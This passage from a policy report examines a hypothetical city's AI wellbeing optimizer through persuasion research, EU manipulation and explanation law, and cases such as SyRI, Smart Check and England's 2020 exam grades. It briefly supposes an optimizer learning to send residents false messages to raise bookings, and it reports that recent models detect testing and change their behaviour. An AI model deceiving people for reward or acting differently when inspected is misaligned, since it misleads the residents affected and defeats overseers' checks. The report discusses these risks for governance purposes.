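A much larger study measured the effect of personalization separately and found it was small. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions by up to 27 per cent. Personalization added less than one percentage point of attitude change on average. Models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more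 persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

The city should worry more about the loss of accuracy than about the small gain from personalization. A system rewarded for lunch bookings could learn to send the widower false messages that his neighbours are going. Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle easily rules this out, since no council could defend it publicly.

AI labels seem to do little to make AI-written messages less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on public policies. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Telling people that an AI wrote them made no significant difference, even though almost everyone believed the label.

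A label about authorship doesn't explain why a particular person received the message. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), Fabio Carrella and colleagues found that political advertisements matched to people's personalities kept a persuasive advantage even when people were warned about the targeting. But in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (2019), Tami Kim and colleagues found that advertisements became less effective when companies revealed that they had inferred facts about the viewer or tracked her on other websites. The line about loneliness would reveal such an inference. It might put people off, and the city should expect to lose some bookings by including it.

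The evidence weakens Yeung's claim that hypernudges are extraordinarily strong, which she bases on how the technology works rather than on measured effects. The best current estimate is that information about a person adds little to an AI's ability to change that person's political opinions. In Facebook's experiment on emotions, when the company hid some positive posts, users' own posts contained only about one fewer positive word in every thousand.

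These findings are not a general refutation, for four reasons. The studies mostly measured brief encounters, whereas the city's system could adjust to the same man for years. Accepting a lunch invitation is easier than changing a political opinion, so timing might matter more. A small average effect becomes large in total when one operator reaches everybody. If personalization raised acceptance by half a percentage point, 500 more of the city's 100,000 residents would say yes. Finally, the studies from 2025 used models available at the time, so they don't establish a limit on what later models can do.

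Even a weak hypernudge can violate the publicity condition, because the condition concerns whether the city could defend its method openly. A weak effect does less harm, but it also leaves the city with less excuse for secrecy, since hiding the prediction would lead to very few extra lunches.

### The EU ban on manipulative AI

European law regulates manipulation more narrowly. Article 5 of the AI Act, which also contains the ban on social scoring, prohibits an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

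- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. Loneliness is not a listed vulnerability, so the ban probably would not protect a lonely man of 40, though it might protect an isolated man of 85 because of his age.

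Because an effect is enough, the city could not defend itself simply by showing that no official meant to distort anyone's behaviour. According to the Act's preamble, harm can also accumulate over time. Suppose the system learned that people on a certain medicine report higher satisfaction soon after they stop taking it, and began sending them misleading texts about its side effects. If patients stopped treatment and became ill, the city would probably have broken the law.

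The Sunday text would probably fall outside both bans, because a lunch invitation is unlikely to cause significant harm. The same goes for hidden messages that get people to walk more, go to bed earlier or phone their relatives. A wellbeing optimizer could therefore manipulate residents without breaching Article 5, as long as the results were harmless or good for them. Data protection law might still stop the city from inferring loneliness from bus records. To rule out all concealed influence, the council would have to write the publicity condition into the mandate.

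## Reasons owed to the people affected

The city must also justify withholding services. Suppose a woman in group B applied for the counselling in package Y, but the optimizer chose package X. The city wrote to her, "We could not offer you this service because another package produced more total satisfaction." This explanation is true and clear, but it may not be the kind of reason the city owes her.

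### Cause, rule and justification

A person affected by the software's choice might want to know what led to it, what rule the software was applying, or why the city should have that rule.

| Kind of reason | What the city could write |
|---|---|
| Cause of the outcome | "Our model predicted a gain of 0.10 points for each of 80,000 people from package X, and 0.30 for each of 20,000 people from package Y." |
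| Rule behind it | "Each week the city funds the affordable package with the largest predicted total gain, and everyone's points count equally." |
| Justification for the rule | "The council chose equal weights because…" |

The letter she received summarizes the rule but does not justify it. The city might be unable to finish the sentence in the last row, for instance if an engineer left the weights equal because that was the software's default.

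A justification can't replace the other two. Officials could find a good argument for X afterwards even if the software had picked it because of a data error. Lazar calls this a "mere justification", because it defends the decision without explaining how anyone reached it. He adds that people may need explanations most when a decision has no justification at all.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how useful knowing the rule can be. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes how the algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and then had no work for six months would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including while she was claiming benefits. Once campaigners publicized the method, people could correct their own debt notices without learning how the program had processed their files.

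### What technical methods can explain

Computer scientists have several techniques for explaining a model's output, including two that describe its causes. Feature attribution estimates how much each input, such as age or rent arrears, raised or lowered a prediction. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the inputs that would have produced a different result.

A counterfactual can help someone who was refused a loan, since she may learn that she would have qualified with £2,000 less debt. It is almost useless to the woman in group B. Package X led by 2,000 WELLBYs, and one person's satisfaction can't rise by more than 10 points, so no change in her own record would have altered the choice. The choice would have changed only if the predicted gain for her whole group had been above 0.40 points or had been given more weight, and a counterfactual can't establish how much weight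 that gain should have.

Another technique trains a simpler model to imitate the complex one. This might reveal a pattern, such as the system predicting small gains for people over 70 who live alone. No councillor adopted this pattern as a rule, and the engineers may not have noticed it. Finding it is useful because it might conflict with the rule that the council did adopt. But examining the model can't justify equal weights, because any argument for them would have to come from the people who chose them.

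### Could she accept the reason?

According to the letter, she must go without because other people's smaller gains add up to more than her group's larger ones. John Rawls objected to this reasoning in *A Theory of Justice*. A person may sensibly accept a painful hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, since the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. Rawls argued that utilitarianism treats a whole society as if it were one such person, and so "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", a problem known as the *separateness of persons*. The woman gets nothing from X that could make up for losing Y.

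Westerstrand (2025) explains in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems* that Rawls's own principles permit social and economic inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged. That seems to favour Y, but the principles apply only loosely here. Rawls wrote them for a society's main institutions, not for weekly choices between services, and he measured advantage by things like income and rights instead of satisfaction. Westerstrand would extend them to private companies whose digital systems strongly affect people's chances in life, and the city's contractor might be one of those companies.

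In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon holds that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that each person may object only on her own behalf. In his best-known example, a technician is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must stop the broadcast however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as the technician's.

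In the city, the woman's complaint against X is three times as large as anyone's complaint against Y, and she starts out less satisfied. On a strict reading of the test, she could reasonably reject the rule "always choose the largest total".

Aggregationists, who think that gains to different people can be added together, reply that the strict test has absurd results. It would require giving one person 0.30 points instead of giving 80,000 people 0.29 points each, a total of 23,200 WELLBYs. They also argue that the woman herself would choose X if she followed the economist John Harsanyi's proposal to choose rules as if one had an equal chance of being anybody. Without knowing her group, she would expect 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 points from X and 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 from Y.

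This is a better reason than the one in the letter, because it appeals to a choice she might have made. Rawls answered that people in such a position should guard against the worst outcome instead of gambling on the average. His caution is persuasive when someone could lose her freedom, but less so when the stake is 0.30 points. The woman can answer more simply that she never had an equal chance, because she was always in group B and the same rule passes her over every week. If the packages varied enough for her group to win its share of the time, she could accept "it was somebody else's turn" as a reason.

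Some philosophers take a middle position, letting small claims add up only if each is reasonably close in size to the largest claim on the other side. This protects the home care clients threatened by package V, who would each lose about 19 times as much as anyone else would gain. It probably doesn't protect the woman, because her possible gain is only three times that of a person in group A. If the smaller gains may be added up, X wins. Her strongest objection is therefore that the same people keep losing and were worse off to begin with. An acceptable letter would have to address this objection, perhaps by describing what the council does for group B outside the optimizer.

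The city could try to avoid the argument by asking an AI model trained on human values to choose the weights. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov (2025) examine three ways of giving a model such values: collecting many people's moral judgements, training it on human ratings of its answers, and giving it a written set of principles. They argue that none of these gives people who reasonably disagree a good reason to accept the model's answers on controversial questions. The answers are not reliable enough evidence of what is right, and the people who supplied the ratings or principles had no political authority to settle the matter for others. A letter explaining that the model was trained on the views of thousands of people would have both weaknesses. If the council had voted on the weight, it could at least give a political reason to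 someone who still thought the weight was wrong.

### The argument from opacity

The predicted gains may themselves come from a model that no official can interpret. The political theorists Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari, whose work *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* draws on, argue that this can undermine the democratic legitimacy of public authorities. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

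1. Officials' decisions are legitimate only if they serve ends set by a democratic lawmaker and rest on reasons connecting those ends to the case.
2. The people affected, and others with a stake, must have access to those reasons, because citizens need to be able to *see* that the state treats them as equals.
3. Machine learning judges a case by its statistical similarity to other cases, which is not a reason about this particular case.
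4. Even the statistical grounds are mostly inaccessible, because the models are hard to inspect, poorly understood and often secret.
5. A decision determined by machine learning therefore fails to meet the conditions for legitimacy.

Police may fine a motorist because they measured her speed, but not because she drives a model of car that is popular with speeding drivers. The third premise is convincing for penalties like this. It is weaker for budgets, which have always relied on averages. A council doesn't examine each future patient before it builds a clinic. The fourth premise is a bigger problem for the city. If no official can explain why the model predicted a gain of 0.30 for package Y instead of 0.40, the woman can't tell whether counselling does little for people like her or whether too few of them answered the survey.

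One objection is that human officials are opaque too. A police officer who recognizes a suspect usually can't say how, and people often invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. Lazar replies that public explanations don't require knowing an official's private thoughts. They concern which procedure officials followed, what evidence they used, whether they treated like cases alike and who had the authority to decide. A human institution can answer these questions from its records, and one that uses software could too.

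Beckman and his co-authors accept part of the objection. They see no new problem if software takes over a step that officials never explained, such as matching a driver to the photograph on a licence. They would also allow opaque models within an institution that gives public reasons for adopting them and doesn't automate appeals. Their conclusion is therefore narrower than the premises suggest, because it sets conditions for the institution and doesn't require officials to understand every prediction.

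Some opacity is also easy to remove. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that the sentencing tool COMPAS is simple enough for a statistician to assess, but secrecy keeps outsiders from doing so. A court or legislature could fix that by ordering disclosure. Disclosure helps less with recent AI models that detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Rost compared only six governance arrangements, rated them alone, and presents the patterns as hypotheses. The comparison gives the city a reason to prefer a simple prediction model to one that scores slightly better but may behave misleadingly when inspected.

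### Explaining to the public and to one person

Lazar argues that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person a decision affects. Any reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out whether officials have the right to their power and are using it properly. Otherwise the public is authorizing something it doesn't understand, much like a patient who gives uninformed consent. He imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents to be litter constables and keeps no record of their names. A stranger orders a woman to pick up some rubbish. She can't tell whether the stranger is a constable or an impostor, so the town has failed to give its constables authority over her.

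On this view, the city would have to publish the objective, say what data it used, and show who made each important choice and who authorized that person to make it, but it would not need to explain every calculation. It would also have to disclose how easily the result could change. If the predicted gain for Y could easily be 0.41 instead of 0.30, the public should know that the choice of X depends on an uncertain estimate. Lazar accepts that full disclosure can help people game a system, a danger when survey answers affect services. In such cases, officials can explain the sensitive details privately to the public's representatives.

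Many people would prefer a more effective but unexplained medical treatment to a less effective, well-understood one, and might feel the same about the optimizer. Lazar answers that medicine has safeguards that the exercise of power often lacks: treatments are tested in trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients share interests. The city could run some trials, but a contractor whose fee depends on the score does not fully share the woman's interests.

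Vredenburgh starts instead from individuals' need for *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to influence rules, plan around them and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. She argues that people have a right to explanations that protect this ability in institutions they can't realistically avoid. Evidence that something went wrong isn't always enough to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs and was turned down for all of them after taking personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and wouldn't know whether "red" was a fair reason to reject them.

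Personal explanations for everyone would be expensive, and simple ones might be too vague to use. Vredenburgh proposes explaining the main rules and the reasons for them, and providing free experts who help people understand how the rules apply. Her example is Indiana, which partly automated its welfare system. Claimants received "failure to cooperate" notices and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which signature or document was missing.

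*No right to an explanation* argues instead that in most cases people have no such right, whether they want an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision or base their claim on public reason. The disagreement matters less in the woman's case because Vredenburgh allows more general explanations when an institution is distributing benefits than when it is imposing harms or withholding entitlements. The council never guaranteed the counselling, so a public explanation for all of group B, with an adviser she could call, might be enough. Someone losing guaranteed home care would have a much stronger claim to a personal explanation.

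### Principles, reason letters and a second look

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes a similar compromise for cases where nobody can explain each decision. An institution would publish stable principles stating what its system is meant to do and what it will not do. It would send short, plain letters giving reasons for decisions with significant consequences, and offer a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. The letters would use the same terms as the published principles and connect them to the facts of the case.

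This would clearly help the woman. She could read the rule in the principles and learn from the letter how it led to X, without anyone having to interpret the model. But the original letter already nearly meets a requirement for short, plain reasons, and it contains no defence of equal weights. That defence has to come from another part of the proposal, under which a recognized public body adopts the rules and explains their trade-offs. If a city adopted the letters without this step, residents would get clear explanations of how the rule was applied, but nobody would have justified the rule itself.

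The proposal also aims at perceived legitimacy, which is easier to produce than actual legitimacy. It cites research in China in which the forms of law alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people see even online censorship as more legitimate, and it warns that institutions may use such forms for show. A city should therefore check whether the reasons in its letters determined the decision, as well as whether recipients feel better about it, since a language model could write a convincing letter citing reasons that played no part.

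### Explanation rights in EU law

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people subject to certain automated decisions access to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* describes a legal dispute over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the dispute in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor.

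The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complex formula would not. A company that claims trade secrets must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see.

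The ruling requires companies to disclose causes and at least part of the rule, but not to show that the rule is good. It may also give the woman in group B very little, because the city could argue that it chose a package for whole groups and made no automated decision about her. Her position would be stronger if the system had used individual applicants' records to rank them for counselling.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems as the basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers those effects harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential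 benefits and services. A system that only compares packages might fall outside the list.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review, reports that the July 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems on this list until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, on remedies, but it depends on a system counting as high-risk, so it is unclear whether a resident could rely on it before December 2027. If she succeeded, the city would have to explain what part the optimizer played and that X had the larger predicted total, but it would not have to defend counting everyone's points equally.

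## Contesting a decision and contesting the objective

Suppose the woman in group B reads the city's explanation and wants to challenge the refusal. She could argue that the city got her case wrong, perhaps by mistakenly recording that she was already receiving counselling. Or she could argue that the city should not choose services by counting everyone's points equally. Most appeal systems allow only the first kind of argument.

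In a *decision-level contest*, someone claims that the system misapplied its rules or data in one case. In an *objective-level contest*, someone claims that the system uses the wrong target, weights or constraints.

| | Decision-level contest | Objective-level contest |
|---|---|---|
| Who has standing | The person affected, or someone acting for her | Any resident subject to the system, or a group acting for residents |
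| Evidence needed | Her records, the rule, and the log of how the software applied it | The published objective, results for each group, and results under other weights |
| Forum | A reviewing official, then an ombudsman or tribunal | The body that gave the mandate, or a court if the objective breaks the law |
| Remedy | A corrected decision for her | A changed objective for everyone, with the system suspended meanwhile if necessary |

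The levels differ in what people claim, not in how many people claim it. If the city misrecorded a thousand residents, their complaints would all be decision-level, and one hearing could settle them. A single resident who disputes the equal weights is contesting the objective.

### When every refusal is correct

Suppose 1,000 members of group B applied for counselling and all of them appeal after the system chooses package X. The reviewer checks their records and finds that X would still produce 8,000 WELLBYs, compared with 6,000 for package Y. Even if 100 of them prove that counselling would raise their satisfaction by a full point instead of 0.30, Y's total rises by only 70. About 2,860 residents would have to win the same appeal before the choice changed.

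The city could truthfully report that it had reviewed every refusal and that each was correct under the objective, but that would not answer residents who think gains for group B should count for more. The reviewer couldn't help them by quietly using a weight of 1.5, because that would override the council and favour people who appealed over people who didn't.

Similar problems arise when a system ranks individual applicants. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, analyse systems that serve the highest-ranked category first and move down until the money runs out. They assume that everyone within a category has the same chance, so there is no discrimination inside categories. Groups can still fare very differently. For example, 100 people from each of the city's groups might apply for counselling, with 80 from group A and 20 from group B in the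 high-priority category:

| Places available | Places for group A | Places for group B |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 90 | 60 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 |

With 150 places, group A's applicants are one and a half times as likely to get one. With 50, they are four times as likely, even though nobody has changed the ranking or made a mistake. Moon and Guha show that under strict ranking the relative gap can grow without limit as resources become scarcer. An applicant's appeal will only confirm that the city put her in the right category.

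### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools, England's Education Secretary cancelled the summer exams. He directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to oversee calculated grades with a distribution similar to that of earlier years. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. An algorithm then adjusted the grades, mainly using each school's past results. HEPI's *The exams catastrophe* (2020) cites a newspaper report from 7 August, six days before results day, that nearly 40 per cent of teachers' A-level grades would be lowered.

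Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, explained the difficulty to MPs that September (House of Commons Education Committee, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services*, 2020). If 1,000 students each have an 80 per cent chance of an A, all of them can reasonably think of themselves as A-grade students. In a normal year, about 200 would have a bad day in the exam and get a B. The algorithm had to reproduce that result without any exam, so it assigned the lower grades using statistics and the teachers' rankings.

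A student who lost an A this way had almost no grounds for appeal. Schools could report wrong data, and students could complain that a teacher had been biased or failed to do the job properly, but there was no exam paper to re-mark. "What is it that you are appealing about?" Taylor asked. Shortly before results day, Ofqual widened the grounds slightly. According to Halfon (2020), in *The unconscious bias of standardised grades*, a school could appeal if its earlier students were not representative of its current ones. This let a school argue that the method suited it badly, but not that the method was wrong for everyone.

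The public dispute was about what the grades were for. Ofqual judged fairness across the whole population, and Taylor pointed out that standardizing had reduced private schools' advantage compared with using teachers' grades alone. Critics answered that the algorithm relied more on teachers' grades in classes of fewer than 15, which are common in private schools. Government figures also showed that the algorithm had cut results at grade C and above by 10.42 per cent for pupils from poorer backgrounds and by 8.34 per cent for pupils from richer backgrounds. An appeal panel could confirm both sides' numbers but could not choose between their ideas of fairness.

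No forum existed for that choice, so protests and political pressure settled it within days. Results came out on 13 August. Two days later Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams and withdrew them the same evening, after the Education Secretary objected. On 17 August the government abandoned the calculated grades and let teachers' grades stand. This changed the objective for everybody, but the change was rushed and created new losers. One MP said he was receiving more complaints about the reversal than he had received about the original A-level results. A student who thought her teacher had underrated her still had no independent evidence to appeal with.

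### SyRI

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. It linked records from up to 17 categories, including work, housing, tax and debts, and flagged people for possible investigation. A coalition of campaign groups and two writers sued the state in March 2018 and won on 5 February 2020, in a judgment published in English as *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (The Hague District Court, 2020).

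The court struck down the legal basis for SyRI, which no individual appeal could have done. It held that the legislation violated the right to private life because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. The government had kept the risk model secret, arguing that people might adapt their behaviour if they knew how it worked, so the judges could not check how the system worked or whether it was biased against poor or immigrant residents. The legislation also allowed the use of a great deal of data without prior independent review.

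The judges in the SyRI case accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate purpose and that there was a pressing social need for it. They also acknowledged that a court shouldn't decide as it sees fit how much social value competing interests have. In this report's terms, they found the constraints inadequate but did not reject the target, so the legislature remained free to pursue it with better safeguards.

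Standing was another limit. The court let four organisations sue but not the two writers, who had not shown a concrete connection between their own lives and SyRI's data. This would have been hard to show, since officials had no duty to tell people that the system had processed their records. The court also turned away the National Client Participation Council, which represents people who use benefit agencies, because it was a consultative body without legal personality. The case took about 97 weeks, and the city's optimizer, which makes one choice a week, would make 97 choices in that time.

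### Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid SyRI's faults when it designed Smart Check, an algorithm for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city began the project in 2019, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations. The model used 15 characteristics, left out nationality, gender and age, and could show which data had led to each score. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, prevent up to 125 residents from falling into debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

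In late 2021 the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop. It argued that the experiment affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate, because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's own account of the project, the council also objected to the use of personal data without transparency or democratic control.

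The engineers responded by removing variables that might discriminate, such as year of birth. This dealt with one of the council's complaints, but the council had also demanded that they stop, and they kept working on the narrower problem of bias. When the team tested its first model in May 2022, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The engineers changed how much different cases counted in the training data, after which the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often.

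Despite the fix, bias reappeared in a pilot that began in spring 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications, this time against women and Dutch nationals. The journalists found that Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at choosing them. The city says that it seemed to perform better and produced fewer false alarms. The journalists' account is probably more reliable because they analysed data and model versions that the city had released. Both the journalists and the city agree that the city could not rule out discrimination.

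The alderman responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Opponents of Smart Check got the outcome they wanted, but the city never decided whether their objection was right. The alderman stopped the system because it might be biased. If the pilot had shown no bias, the city would still have had to decide whether to score every applicant to find a small number of frauds.

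Elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, saw this as "being informed" rather than being asked to vote. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, suggested instead building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

Stopping also had a drawback, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The Participation Council's members had said all along that the old system was discriminatory. The city discontinued the council as of 2024.

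### GDPR Article 22

European law gives people some power to contest automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where legislation authorizes the automation, as it most likely would for a city's optimizer, the legislation must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 leaves the details to the legislature.

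The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes many systems. Amsterdam's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, states that Smart Check only advised, and that several employees would examine a flagged application before anyone made a decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exclusion by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The court in the SyRI case did not decide whether Article 22 applied, though it found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life.

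EU institutions are now renegotiating Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also have let companies treat automation as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that member states appeared to have removed these changes from their draft. The member states approved their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), but Parliament had yet to adopt one, so the final wording is not settled.

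Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general restriction on automating significant decisions with permission to do so, provided that organizations tell people about the decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British city could therefore automate more decisions than before, and residents would still have a right to contest decisions about them.

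Neither version gives her a right to contest the objective. Data protection law protects individuals against misuse of their data, so its remedies concern what an organisation did to one person. A human who reviews the decision to refuse her has to apply the council's weights, just as the software did. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) defends a right to contest and distinguishes laws that only prescribe a procedure from laws that also supply substantive grounds for a challenge. Even an excellent hearing can't help the woman if the rules give her no ground for challenging the equal weights.

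Group lawsuits often face similar obstacles. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, note that claimants may have to show a concrete injury or have their damages assessed individually, which suits private losses better than harm to the public interest. Making it easier for groups to sue would help only partly, because a court needs a legal limit to enforce, and there may be none where the law leaves the weights to the council.

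Individual rights may also do little to win over the people most affected. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI welfare decisions only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of them. Recipients may have doubted that appeals would work, or they may have objected to the system itself.

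In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Angelina Wang and colleagues offer a way to test whole software systems that predict people's future outcomes and use the predictions to make decisions about them. They studied eight consequential examples and concluded that the same faults recur and that redesign does not easily remove them. For instance, good predictions may not produce good decisions, and the measured outcome may differ from the one that matters. They would make developers prove that such a system is justified, and they provide a list of questions others can use to challenge it. The city's choice between packages isn't quite the kind of system they criticize, because it rests on group averages. But putting the burden of proof on the city would still make sense, because the city has the data and the woman doesn't.

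### A procedure for contesting the objective

The city could give residents a regular way to challenge the objective. The numbers here are only illustrative, and the council would have to set its own:

1. **Publication.** The city publishes the target, weights and constraints, along with the results for each group every three months.
2. **Reruns.** Any 50 residents may ask an independent auditor to repeat the past year's choices under different weights, free of charge.
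3. **Petition.** A challenge goes forward if 1,000 residents sign it, or if a tenth of the people who would lose a service do.
4. **Suspension.** An independent panel may suspend the disputed part of the system for up to eight weeks.
5. **Response.** Within those eight weeks the council must debate the petition in public, vote on it and publish its reasons.

The city should publish the objective before the system runs. Tes' *MPs warn of 2020 GCSE and A-level grading bias* (2020) reported that in July 2020 MPs asked the regulator, Ofqual, to publish its model immediately. Ofqual had explained its principles, but it replied on 6 August that releasing the full method before results day might let students work out their grades, or wrongly think they had (Ofqual, 2020). That may be a good reason to withhold some formulas for a time, but not to postpone an argument about whether grades should follow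 each school's past results.

Reruns would let councillors compare the results of different weights instead of debating the weights in the abstract. In a year when the packages varied, the auditor might find that the software chose group B's package in 6 weeks out of 52 with equal weights, and would have chosen it in 15 weeks at a weight of 1.25 and 27 weeks at 1.5. As Moon and Guha's analysis suggests, the auditor should also vary the budget, since a ranking that looks tolerable with 150 places may look very different with 50. A rerun shows what the software would have chosen, but not how those choices would have affected people's lives. The software's estimates for group B's packages may also be poor, because the city rarely ran them and so learned little about their effects.

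The second petition threshold protects small groups. Package V would have ended home care for 500 people, who couldn't reach 1,000 signatures on their own even if all of them signed. With the lower threshold they would need 50.

The panel has to be independent of anyone who benefits from keeping the system running. A national steering group gave non-binding advice on SyRI projects, and its members came from agencies with an interest in catching fraud. Amsterdam's Participation Council was more independent but could not stop anything. After companies dissolved or ignored several of their own ethics boards, Cohen and Suzor recommended secure tenure and conflict-of-interest rules for people who check AI systems. The city could appoint panel members for fixed terms and bar anyone with a stake in the contractor.

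Suspension also needs a fallback, since doing nothing would leave some people worse off. If the city ran neither package for eight weeks, residents would forgo about 1,230 WELLBYs. If it ran X for four weeks in every five and Y for the fifth, the loss compared with running X throughout would be only about 62 WELLBYs, or £800,000 at the Treasury's price. That loss seems acceptable for a proper hearing, though not for one every month. The council could refuse to hear the same challenge again within a year unless residents brought new evidence.

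Under the duty to respond, the council must answer an objection but may reject it. In Amsterdam, this would have required councillors to vote in 2022 on whether a 3 per cent fraud rate justified scoring every applicant. Removing the year of birth from the model would not have satisfied the duty.

### Organized groups and elections

Petitions favour people with time, money and contacts. A homeowners' association in group A could collect 1,000 signatures much faster than the applicants for counselling, and might use them to demand a lower weight for group B. Cohen and Suzor cite research on online participation in Madrid and Taiwan in which the same well-connected citizens tended to dominate.

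Individual appeals have this fault too. Robert Halfon, who chaired the committee of MPs, wrote that it had found the 2020 exam appeals geared towards the "well-heeled and sharp-elbowed", and argued for more help for other pupils (Halfon 2020). Cohen and Suzor add that a process which ignores groups rarely stops them from forming. It mostly hides their influence and leaves everyone else to act alone. Organizing can help people with few resources because it lets them share work and expertise. The city could reduce the imbalance with free reruns, paid advisers for groups that lack them, and a rule that petitioners disclose who funds them. Some imbalance would remain, which is a good reason for a petition to trigger a vote instead of deciding the matter.

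Another objection is that residents can already change the objective by electing a different council. On this view, the procedure lets the losers of an election reopen its result and gives an unelected panel power over elected councillors. Taylor took a similar view of the exam grades when he told MPs that such a fundamental choice belonged to elected politicians.

The procedure leaves the final choice with elected politicians. The panel can only pause the system, and the council could end a suspension early by voting on the petition. Elections are also an imprecise way to choose a weight, because the system makes 208 choices in a four-year term and a voter who cares about group B's weight must also consider housing, roads and taxes. Cohen and Suzor draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that citizens need not only a vote but also ways to challenge decisions between elections.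 A majority may overlook a threat to an interest that everyone shares if only a minority experiences the threat. Most of group A would want counselling to be available if they became depressed, but they may not notice that the system keeps choosing other options.

The council might still vote to keep equal weights, because group A is the majority. Group B's residents would then have lost a vote on the weights themselves, after a public debate in which councillors had seen the rerun and had to give their reasons.

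## Exit, voice and the right to opt out

Residents who lose a vote on the weights may leave the system instead of arguing again. The economist Albert Hirschman compared these responses in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). *Exit* means leaving an organisation or giving up its product. *Voice* means staying and trying to change the organisation through complaints, petitions, appeals, votes or organising.

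Hirschman began by asking why Nigeria's state railway kept performing badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. He concluded that the lorries drew away the customers who would have complained the most, while public money covered the lost income, so the managers faced neither angry customers nor bankruptcy. He saw the same danger in state schools when the parents who care most about quality move their children to private ones.

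This could easily happen in the city. Suppose a petition to raise group B's weight needs 1,000 signatures, and 1,200 residents would sign it. If the 300 who can best afford private counselling pay for it and lose interest in the petition, only 900 signatures remain and the council never has to vote. The remaining 900 residents are also likely to be poorer and less well connected than those who left.

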